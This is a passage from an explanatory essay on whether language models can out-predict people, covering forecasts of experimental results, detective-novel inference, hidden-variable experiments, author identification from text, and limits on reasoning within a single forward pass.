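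The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data. On 15 very large studies that tested many treatments at once, it was lower but comparable to that of expert forecasters. GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study, noted that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, and that combining them with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

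Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, separated the part of the error that comes from chance. Economists often register the plan of a trial publicly before they run it. Vivalt gave six models such plans, without web access, and asked for the effects that the finished papers later reported. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers released since May 2026, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. For 538 of these questions the standard error was available, so Vivalt could subtract the error that sampling alone would cause:

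| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

Sampling noise adds 0.0091 to the error in every row, because no forecaster can predict it. It makes up 22 per cent of the error for the average of the other papers but 39 per cent for Astra, so its share grows as forecasts improve. The remaining 0.0145 of Astra's error corresponds to a typical error of 0.12 standard deviations. Better inference might reduce that, but some of it probably reflects local conditions that the plans leave out. Forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans, although those studies may have been more predictable.

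To guard against leaks, Vivalt used only results released after each model's training data ended and searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and CVs. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They recalled none from the sample, but did recognise some from papers excluded because of earlier disclosures. Astra still beat the simple average without the ten papers it had predicted best. The study did not compare the models with human forecasters on the same questions.

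### Natural science, medicine and machine learning

Models did far worse on questions from physics, biology and chemistry. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025. Most of the questions require a number or a free-form answer. Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly, while experts in each subfield answered about 20 per cent correctly.

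The experts were better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They got about 5 per cent right on questions they rated impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable. The models' ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy. But on BrainBench, the difference in loss between the two versions was a useful measure of confidence, and in Vivalt's study the results fell inside the models' 80 per cent ranges about as often as they should have, except with the oldest model. So the first models may have been bad at rating themselves in words, rather than at prediction generally.

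Leaks are harder to rule out than publication dates suggest. *CT Open* (2026), which describes a platform for predicting clinical trial outcomes, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a knowledge cutoff of August 2025. SciPredict tested the same model on papers collected from a date five months before that cutoff, so its training data may have included some of them. *CT Open* tested Opus 4.5 on one set of trials with results it might have seen and on another with later results. On the later set, it trailed two older models, o3-mini and GPT-5, on four measures. Any leaks in SciPredict would have raised the scores, so they can't explain why the scores were low.

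In machine learning, researchers can avoid leaks by running new experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and make changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the code and the planned change. Across 269 changes, the predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in outcomes and got the direction of the change right 82 per cent of the time.

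When the real change was 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that the models underestimate large changes. But good forecasts of partly unpredictable outcomes show the same pattern, because the largest changes are usually due in part to causes the forecaster can't see. The fitted values also imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too large.

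The study has no human comparison, but *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) includes one on a similar task. Forecasters had to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Groups of five specialists judged 45 pairs of ideas about language models, and the majority was right 48.9 per cent of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs and a tool for finding papers scored 64.4 per cent. The difference was only seven pairs, and choosing the best expert on each topic afterwards would have raised the human score to 60 per cent. The system also scored 63.6 per cent on unpublished ideas, whose results could not have been available to it.

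### News events

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, that the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that works with superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems had kept improving while the human baseline had stayed the same.

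Some of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price works as a probability. Forecasters are given this price, and Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether they improved on it. Of the 527 people and systems that had taken part by August, 442 scored worse than the price and none reliably beat it. A program that copied the price would have done about as well as the best of them. The uncertainty left in the price could be chance, or it could come from evidence that neither the traders nor the forecasters used well, and the scores can't distinguish the two.

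Other comparisons favour people. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, describes tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus in which professionals outscored AI systems four quarters in a row from mid-2024, although one of those leads was within the margin of error. The review also questions claims based on events that have already happened, because the answers leak easily into such tests. In July 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the very best human forecasters were still slightly ahead but that AI would probably catch up in about six months.

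Unlike a model predicting a news page, many of these systems search for recent information before they answer. This lowers the information floor, so part of their success comes from having more evidence.

### Wider reading or better reasoning

Models might outperform experts because they reason better or because they have absorbed more of the literature. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. These came to 1.3 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 20 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. The model scored 63 per cent on BrainBench, level with the experts. A network this small reasons poorly by any ordinary test, so expert-level scores on BrainBench don't require expert-level reasoning. Larger models scored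 another 18 points higher, but they were trained on more text and also had more capacity for inference, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, and presents this as evidence that language models are general pattern learners. But by the chain rule, a predictor that had learned the true probabilities would rank the two versions of an abstract the same way in either direction, however it computed those probabilities. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models don't reason, though it does show that a model can do well without following an abstract's argument in the order a person would. The models and the experts also found different abstracts difficult. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with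 0.75 between two models.

If better reasoning were the main source of skill, giving a model more time to reason should help a lot. It did help the strongest models in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Opus 5.5 explained 35 per cent of the variation at its lowest reasoning setting and 49 per cent at its highest. In economics, a lower setting with a tighter length limit had effects ranging from a 4 per cent decrease in squared error to a 9 per cent increase, and most of the changes could have been due to chance. Luo and colleagues had suspected that predictions in neuroscience combine many weak and noisy signals, so they expected step-by-step deduction to add little.

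More evidence often improves predictions as much as more reasoning does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of AI research experiments. Adding the results of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predictions and results by 0.27, and could improve the ranking more than switching to another model or raising the reasoning setting. In SciPredict, background facts selected by experts raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, while facts that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

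None of the comparisons with experts cleanly meets the standard for superhuman cognition, because the experts had read much less than the models and could not finish reading the same papers even if they were given them. A model that draws a better conclusion from a million papers than any person could is superhuman in one sense, even if each step of its inference is ordinary. To test the quality of the inference, researchers would need evidence limited enough for an expert to master. The task that Bansal and colleagues set nearly meets this requirement, because most of the relevant information is in a short program and a proposed change, but they did not test people on it.

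### Text prediction or later training

BrainBench provides the best evidence that training on ordinary text prediction can teach a model to predict results. The researchers read the models' choices directly from the loss, and models trained only to predict text did better than versions further trained for conversation. The small GPT-2 was trained only on text prediction. This supports Yudkowsky's point that learning about the world helps a model predict results sections, at least when the regularities are spread across many papers.

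The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests a larger role for later training. On 1,585 pairs of ideas, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent before they trained it on the outcomes of earlier comparisons and 77 per cent afterwards. They described the first score as no better than guessing, but they also counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25 per cent under that rule. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45 to 54 per cent, so the method worked well only with a model that had already learned enough from its earlier training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small models trained on past outcomes could match or beat much larger general ones.

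Specialized training had mattered less in news forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the most successful approach until then as an off-the-shelf model with a good search for context. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on forecasting questions they had generated from daily news.

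A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay suggested testing where a model's ability comes from by asking it to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then to predict the words of a person thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human reasoning. Opus 5.5's gains from longer reasoning look like a result of this kind, but they can't be credited to text prediction alone, because developers now train such models specifically to reason before they answer. A cleaner test would measure a current model's loss on new results sections before that reasoning training begins.

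## A story whose author already knows the culprit

A results section depends on observations that the earlier parts of the paper leave out, but a detective novel should present the evidence before the answer. The writer can choose the murderer first and then invent clues to fit, while the reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues quote a 2019 talk in which Ilya Sutskever used the example of a detective novel.

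Sutskever gave a fuller version in a conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, recorded the day after GPT-4 launched, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, he described the last page of a complicated novel, where the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. He argued that as a model gets better at predicting that name, its understanding of the text keeps growing. Huang added that the prediction takes a fair amount of reasoning about the characters and their intentions. Sutskever replied that reasoning still lagged behind the models' other capabilities, and that having a network think out loud helped a great deal.

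### One clue and three suspects

Suppose a novel has three suspects, Alder, Birch and Crane, and the writer picks the murderer by rolling a die. Each suspect has a probability of 1/3, so the uncertainty about the name is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The writer then decides whether to mention muddy boots in Alder's hall, and does so 80 per cent of the time if Alder is guilty and 20 per cent of the time if Birch or Crane is. Writing the scene takes nothing more than these frequencies. A reader who comes across the boots has to reverse them with Bayes' theorem:

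$$P(\text{Alder}\mid\text{boots})=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot 0.8}{\tfrac13\cdot 0.8+\tfrac13\cdot 0.2+\tfrac13\cdot 0.2}=\frac23.$$

Birch and Crane are left with 1/6 each, and the remaining uncertainty is

$$\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac32+2\cdot\tfrac16\log_2 6\approx 1.25\ \text{bits}.$$

If there are no boots, Alder's probability of guilt falls to 1/9 and 1.39 bits of uncertainty remain. Boots appear in 40 per cent of such novels, so the average uncertainty over both cases is 1.34 bits, and this one possible clue reduces uncertainty by about 0.25 bits on average. If boots do appear and a second independent clue of the same strength also points to Alder, the probability of guilt rises to 89 per cent and the uncertainty falls to 0.61 bits. A third such clue raises the probability to 97 per cent and lowers the uncertainty to 0.23 bits.

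This is easy because each clue bears on the suspects separately, but in a good mystery the clues interact. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) uses Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* as its example. The doctor who narrates the novel is the killer, and his false alibi depends on a dictaphone playing in the victim's room. A moved chair means little until the reader thinks of a hidden machine, and the alibi looks sound until the reader thinks about the chair, so the reader has to weigh whole explanations against each other. With six suspects and ten open yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain witness lied, there are 6 × 2¹⁰ = 6,144 possible stories behind the text, while the writer had to keep track of only one.

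### Misleading clues and missing ones

The percentages in the example describe how writers place clues. In a real investigation, muddy boots may well point to the guilty person, but novelists like to plant evidence against the innocent. Suppose they put the boots in Alder's hall 20 per cent of the time when Alder is guilty and 40 per cent of the time when Alder is innocent. Finding the boots there then lowers the probability of Alder's guilt from 1/3 to 1/5. A model can therefore get better at predicting the name by learning the habits of the genre, without getting better at solving crimes.

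Wagner and colleagues built a formal model of mystery readers that separates these two skills. The "gullible" reader follows the most obvious clues, the "brilliant" reader draws the best possible conclusion from the clues alone, and the "know-it-all" reader also knows exactly how likely writers are to produce each possible story. The know-it-all corresponds to a text predictor with unlimited computation, and its remaining uncertainty about the culprit's name is the information floor for that name.

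They measure how uninformed a reader is by the expected loss on the murderer's name, and they call a reader strongly surprised if that loss is higher than an even guess would give. With three suspects, an even guess gives a loss of 1.58 bits, while a reader who has followed the false trail and assigns the real murderer a probability of only 5 per cent loses 4.3 bits. They proved that if the clues are sufficient, a reader whose inferences are close to the brilliant reader's cannot be strongly surprised. Misdirection therefore gives a naive predictor a higher loss than having no clues would, and better inference can avoid that extra loss.

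Some mysteries don't contain enough clues, so the barrier is missing information. Charles Dickens died in 1870 before finishing *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and several other writers have since written endings. As Wagner and colleagues note, a reader who knew the full distribution of endings still could not tell which one a given writer would choose.

Wagner and colleagues also had people read real stories and name the most likely culprit as they read, and compared their answers with those of a language model playing the gullible reader. In three of six Sherlock Holmes stories, people had almost no advantage over the model, which the researchers interpret as a lack of usable clues. This did not happen in any of the five Hercule Poirot stories. But people would also have had no advantage if the culprit was obvious early on, and the model did do much better on the Holmes stories. It was right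 at about 66 per cent of points in the text, compared with 36 per cent for Poirot, including points after the solution.

Knowledge of the genre can also mislead people. In one Holmes story, "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the gullible reader did better than the people, perhaps because the people expected a twist and dismissed the obvious suspect.

### Language models as detectives

Famous mysteries are a poor test of a model's reasoning, because the training data may contain the solution. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) asked GPT-4o and two related models to name the culprit in mysteries that are out of copyright. The models did well on the original texts but worse after some name changes, particularly when the new names belonged to well-known people or fictional figures. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) report that GPT-4o identified 84 per cent of the culprits and that changing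 the names lowered its accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent, which they take as a sign that it had seen the stories before.

They also review two older tests with human results. On *True Detective*, a set of puzzles of around 1,200 words each, GPT-4 solved 38 per cent and people solved between 40 and 60 per cent. On the shorter scenarios of *DetectBench*, the best model answered 62 per cent correctly and people answered 74 per cent correctly.

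For their own test, Leelawat and Griffin adapted a board game whose publisher does not put the cases online. A player reads an introduction, visits about 15 locations in any order and answers the same questions after each one. A whole case is about 2,900 words long. Five computer science students worked through 11 cases with 37 questions. They earned an hourly wage, with double pay for the best score on each case. An automatic marker gave each answer 0 to 3 points, and it agreed with human markers about as often as they agreed with one another. The overall score is the mean of the first two columns.

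| | Average during the case | With all the evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |

Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5, a model from August 2025, would outscore 98 per cent of people like these students. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 86 to 100 per cent, because there were so few people and questions. The comparison is fairer than the forecasting tests against scientists, since the students and the model work from the same few pages. But the best of five students is not the best human detective. GPT-5's lead over the best student also shrank from 0.50 points during the case to 0.11 once all the evidence was in.

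Most of the advantage therefore came from guessing well from little information. When GPT-5 had read only the introduction, its lead over the average student was larger on questions that called for generalizing from past experience, so wide reading may explain part of the lead. Both models in the table did worse relative to people on longer cases.

In a newer test, models followed a false trail. Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, asked models to select the key sentences and the people involved in two mysteries that professional writers wrote with both real clues and misdirection. On the second story, 31 of 37 usable runs across eight models settled on the same wrong group of characters. The models selected one incriminating sentence 25 times and never selected the neighbouring sentence, which pointed to innocence. Two stories are too few to rank models or to show how common the failure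 is, and Zou and Xu have not yet published the scores of the people who played the same mysteries.

These tests score answers to questions, while Sutskever's argument concerns the loss on a single name, which is a very small part of the total loss on a novel. If a novel has 100,000 tokens and a model loses 3 bits on each, the total is 300,000 bits. An even guess among three suspects accounts for 1.58 of those bits. Knowing the culprit also helps the model predict other passages, such as what the murderer says when the police arrive, but most of the loss has little to do with the crime.

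### Hidden cells

In artificial data, researchers can make the hidden cause matter throughout and calculate the lowest achievable prediction error exactly. Finzi and colleagues did this with a program that draws a random string Z, shows the network only part of it, and then prints a result computed from the whole string. The program has access to all of Z, as a novelist knows the murderer, but the network has to infer the missing part to predict the result well.

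Their first experiment used the chaotic cellular automaton rule 30 on a ring of 32 cells. The program ran the rule for 4 steps, instead of the 48 that their networks had failed to predict in the experiment without hidden cells. It hid the first h cells of the starting row from the network, with h between 0 and 5, and the network had to predict the final row cell by cell. There are 2ʰ equally likely ways to fill in the hidden cells. If each leads to a different final row, the floor is h bits for the whole row.

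With h = 5, there are 32 candidates for the missing cells. A cell can influence only cells up to four places away in four steps, so 13 of the 32 final cells depend on the missing ones, and the network can compute the other 19 directly. If it treated all 13 as coin flips, its loss would be 13 bits, but the minimum is 5. To reach that minimum, it could run all 32 candidates forwards and, as each final cell appears, drop the candidates that disagree with it. After enough cells, only one candidate is left, and the rest of the row is certain.

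The trained networks' loss settled at the floor of h bits for every h, but the computation needed to get there grew exponentially with h, which fits a strategy of testing all the candidates. The measured learnable structure also rose with h. Producing a final row takes 4 × 32 = 128 cell updates. Testing every candidate takes 4,096 updates when five cells are missing and about 134 million when 20 are. Unless there is a shortcut, inferring the missing cells therefore takes more computation when a few are missing and becomes infeasible when many are. Six values of h are a short range for establishing exponential growth, and we can't tell from the loss curves how the networks made the inference.

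### A hidden table

The second experiment had a hidden cause that a network can infer with little computation. A Markov chain is a sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A table of eight rows, each listing the probabilities of what follows one symbol, completely describes a chain with eight symbols. For every example, Finzi and colleagues drew a new random table, hid h of its rows, and printed the remaining rows followed by a sequence of 512 symbols that the program had generated from the full table.

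When the current symbol's row is visible, the network only has to look up the probabilities. When the row is hidden, the network can estimate them by counting what followed that symbol earlier in the sequence. Suppose D has come up 20 times before and A followed it 12 times. If all possible rows were equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the probability that A comes next is (12 + 1)/(20 + 8) ≈ 0.46. Each symbol occurs 64 times on average in a sequence of this length, so the estimates become fairly accurate.

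The networks first learned to use the visible rows, and relied on each symbol's overall frequency wherever a row was hidden. Later in training, they also learned to infer the hidden rows from the sequence. When one to seven rows were hidden, the final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that combines lookup with this inference. The measured learnable structure was higher in these cases than when no rows were hidden, where lookup is enough, or when all eight were hidden, where only inference helps.

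The program that generated the data contains no such inference. It only looks up a row and draws a symbol at each step. The network learned the method because it lowered the loss, so a model can learn a procedure that its source never used. This undermines one version of the argument for a human ceiling. A perfect predictor has the same probabilities as its source, but it may need different abilities to compute them. The experiment doesn't show that those abilities exceed a person's, since a person could keep the same tally with a pencil.

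### Why predicting a text can take a longer program than writing it

Let z stand for everything the writer decided but did not print. The probability of a text x is a sum over all the possibilities:

$$P(x)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(x\mid z).$$

A program that writes texts picks one hidden string z and generates a text from it. To compute the probability of that text, a program has to account for every z that could have produced it, which means summing up to 2¹⁰⁰ terms if z is 100 bits long.

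With unlimited computation, the second program would barely be longer than the first. It could contain a copy of the writing program and a loop that tries each z, calculates how likely that z is to produce x, and adds up the results. The loop takes the same few instructions for any writing program, so the lengths differ by at most a constant. An observer with unlimited computation therefore only has to learn how the texts were produced.

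If there are too many possibilities to loop through in the time allowed, the predictor needs a shortcut. Keeping a tally works for the Markov chain, but not for rule 30 or for inferring the culprit from a dictaphone and a moved chair. No single shortcut seems to fit every case, so a fast predictor has to contain separate methods for different kinds of hidden cause, which makes its program longer. Finzi and colleagues think it likely, but have not proved, that no fixed constant limits how much longer the best predictor must be than the program that generates the text, even if the predictor gets somewhat more time. If no fast shortcut exists, as with pseudorandom output, there is little for the predictor to learn.

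The extra work comes from having to assign a probability to any given text, not from reading left to right. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with variational autoencoders, networks that model data through hidden variables and are often used for images. A decoder turns hidden variables into data, and an encoder estimates the hidden variables behind a given example. Training requires the encoder in order to estimate probabilities, but the decoder alone can generate new images.

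### The writer as the hidden cause

In ordinary text, the writer is a hidden cause of almost every word. Writers already know who they are, but a model predicts an unsigned post better if it can tell who wrote it, or at least what kind of person did. If the first line contains "colour", a vehicle mentioned later is more likely to be called a "lorry" than a "truck".

The possible gain is easy to calculate. Imagine a million equally likely writers, and suppose that knowing the writer lowers the loss by 0.05 bits per token. On an article of 5,000 tokens, a predictor that ignores the writer's identity loses 250 bits more than one that knows it. A third predictor starts with equal weights on all the writers and updates them as it reads. Writing P_a for the probabilities that writer a would give, its loss is

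$$-\log_2\sum_{b}10^{-6}P_b(x)\;\le\;\log_2 10^{6}-\log_2 P_a(x).$$

The sum is at least as large as the single term for the true writer, so not knowing the name adds at most 20 bits to this predictor's total loss on the article. The h missing bits added to the rule 30 networks' loss in the same way.

Differences in loss between writers are large enough to identify an author. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. If the true author's model has a loss 0.05 bits per token lower than a rival's, the difference over a 200-token passage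 is 10 bits, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true author.

That method needs a list of candidates and a model for each. By November 2026, leading models often needed neither. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that they named many human authors from a single text, without web access or a list of names. Having an AI paraphrase a human text only partly hid its author, because the subject matter still offered hints, so the models were not relying on style alone. Identifying which AI model wrote a text is a much smaller problem, because choosing among a few dozen plausible answers takes only about 5 bits of information.

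Several writers had noticed this ability in the spring, with Claude Opus 4.7. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, gave it 125 unpublished words about a television series, and it named Piper as the most likely author. A friend who tried it on another computer got the same answer. This is plausible, because picking one writer out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, or 0.12 bits from each of the roughly 170 tokens in such a passage. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers from the same words. If Claude's answer was more than a lucky guess, the passage contained enough information to identify Piper, though the other models may have seen less of Piper's work in training.

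The amount of text Claude needed to identify an author varied widely. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who gave Claude shorter and shorter passages. Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy, even after she had removed the most specific biographical details. Stevens, a self-described very minor internet personality, reports the same result in *claude knows who you are*, so fame was not essential. But when another blogger tried four college application drafts from 2003, of 332 to 602 words, the models recognized none of them. Such anecdotes can't establish a success rate, since people are more likely to write about a striking success than a failure.

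Researchers do not seem to have published a test in which people try to identify who wrote the same texts. A close colleague might recognize 125 words by Piper, but no one has read enough to consider every writer on the web. As with the neuroscience abstracts, a model could do better than people on such a test just by having read more. To compare how well people and models infer who wrote a text, researchers could give both the same few samples by writers unknown to either and ask which writer wrote a new passage.

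## Text that took hours to write, predicted in one pass

Writers leave most of their work out of the finished text. A mathematician may spend an afternoon trying substitutions until one makes an integral easy, then publish a solution that opens with that substitution and omits the failed attempts. Little information is missing, because a reader could work out the substitution from the integral itself. But a model predicting the solution has only a single forward pass to find the substitution.

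Yudkowsky's example was a rap battle, which a person might write in an hour. He guessed that GPT-4 had about 200 sequential steps to predict each word. Kulveit replied that people also improvise raps. An hour of writing includes free choices, such as which insult to open with, that no reader could foresee with any amount of computation. The computational barrier includes only the work that someone with enough time could reconstruct from the text so far.

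### What a fixed number of steps rules out

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. Each layer updates the model's representation of every token by combining it with information about earlier tokens. A layer processes all the tokens at once, but only after the layer below has finished. A model with 100 layers therefore performs 100 steps in sequence for each prediction, whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a hard problem. A longer text adds computation to each step but doesn't add steps, because upper layers don't pass results back to lower ones. Those results can reach the lower layers only through a token that the model writes and then reads as input. When a model predicts someone else's text, the next input is the writer's token, so the model can't write down intermediate results to use later.

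Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains how to calculate this limit for a given network. Opaque serial depth, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2026, is the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations that does not pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, wants AI companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their models could do.

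Suppose a page describes a shell game with eight cups. A ball starts under cup 1, and the page lists 64 random swaps of two cups. The list determines where the ball ends up, so the information floor for the final cup is zero. A network that follows one swap per layer needs 64 layers to find the ball. Another network could find it in six rounds by combining neighbouring swaps into 32 rearrangements, then combining those into 16, and so on until one rearrangement describes the whole game. Each further round doubles the number of swaps this network can handle, but for any fixed number of layers, some games are too long.

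Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when each component checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The number of components can grow no faster than a power of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives an example of a problem that is probably outside TC⁰, deciding whether two points in a network, such as two stations on a railway map, are connected.

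According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer can solve the version with one-way connections if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of layers is fixed, their width would probably have to grow faster than any power of the input length. These results rely on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so we cannot infer from them whether a particular model will fail on a particular page.

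### An answer printed before its working

Textbooks and forum posts often give the answer before the working. Suppose the page about the shell game gives the final cup and then the ball's position after every swap. A model that can't follow all 64 swaps in one pass assigns equal probability to the eight cups and loses 3 bits on the answer. It loses nothing on the working, because each position follows from the previous one and a single swap. If the page gives the working first, the model loses nothing on either part, since the answer only repeats the last position. The information floor is zero in both orders, so the 3 bits come entirely from the computational barrier.

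A model that can write before it answers could list the positions in a chain of thought. Each position becomes an input to the next pass, so 64 passes with one easy step each replace a single pass with 64 steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds substantial power on sequential problems. If the chain's length is unlimited, a transformer can carry out any computation a computer can. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested four arithmetic problems, three of them inherently serial, and found that transformers could express the correct function for those three only with a chain of thought.

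Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much models can do without written reasoning. A model's time horizon is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, this horizon has doubled roughly once a year. Thomas Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Redwood attributes most of the later gains to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning in a single pass. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and some of Redwood's questions test recall of facts, which takes little computation.

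### Training models to think before each token

In ordinary training on text, a model predicts each token without first writing out any reasoning. Since 2025, several groups have had the model write a chain of thought before it predicts a token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For each chosen point in a text, the model wrote eight chains of thought, each ending in a guess about what came next. A guess earned a reward of 1 if it matched the actual text and 0 otherwise.

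This reward measures accuracy rather than loss. If a sentence continues with "hence" 60 per cent of the time and "so" 40 per cent, the best strategy is to guess "hence" every time. Correctly estimating the probability of "hence" as 60 per cent rather than 99 does not increase the reward.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, based the reward on the loss instead. Write x for the context, y for the actual next token and c for the thought. Let p be the model's probability with the thought, and p̄ the probability without it, taken from a running average of the model's recent versions. The reward is

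$$r(c)=\log p(y\mid x,c)-\log \bar p(y\mid x).$$

If the thought raises the probability of the actual token from 10 to 40 per cent, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it lowers the probability to 5 per cent, the reward is −1 bit.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues proved that the average reward, over the tokens that could come next, is exactly the amount by which the thought lowers the expected loss. This makes the reward a way to measure the cost barrier. The model writes the thought without seeing the next token, so the thought adds no information about that token and leaves the information floor H(Y | X) where it was. Therefore

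$$\mathbb{E}[r]=L_{\text{without}}-L_{\text{with}}\;\le\;L_{\text{without}}-H(Y\mid X),$$

where the two L's are the expected losses without and with the thought. A thought can remove only loss that lies above the floor. On a coin toss, a model that already gives each side 50 per cent cannot gain anything. If a thought raises its probability for heads to 90 per cent, the reward is 0.85 bits when the coin shows heads and −2.32 bits when it shows tails, for an average of −0.74.

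The average reward can understate how much thinking could help, because it scores one thought at a time. Suppose half of the model's thoughts give the actual token a probability of 80 per cent and the other half give it 20 per cent. The average loss is 1.32 bits, but a predictor that averaged the two probabilities would give the token 50 per cent, for a loss of only 1 bit. The model may also write poor thoughts about a token that it could predict with better thoughts. On the other hand, p̄ comes partly from older versions of the model, so some of the reward may reflect recent training rather than the thought.

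For each training signal, the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or as many as 32,768 tokens for one prediction. This takes so much compute that Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the method to only one random token per document. Even so, the loss of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 1.06 to 0.86 nats per token on a collection of reasoning text and from 1.77 to 1.50 on Wikipedia articles. These figures compare the model before and after training but don't include the trained model without its thoughts, so they don't show how much of the fall came from thinking at the moment of prediction.

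Hatamizadeh and colleagues did control for training computation when comparing scores on maths and science tests. The model averaged 34.2 per cent at the start and 43.4 per cent after RLP. It averaged 38.0 per cent after ordinary training that used a similar amount of computation but about 35 times as much text.

Later work changes the reward, the text or the form of the thought. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares rewards for chains of thought that lead to a known answer. If the model initially gives that answer almost no probability, a reward equal to the probability produces no learning. A logarithmic reward still distinguishes a probability of one in a million from one in ten thousand, a difference of 6.6 bits. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains a model on text with a teacher model's thoughts inserted, then uses reinforcement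 learning to teach it to think before it predicts the next sequence.

*LoopRPT* (2026) runs the same layers several times before each prediction instead of writing out thoughts. A 20-layer network that runs its layers five times gets 100 rounds of computation. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped networks can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

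### Easy and hard tokens

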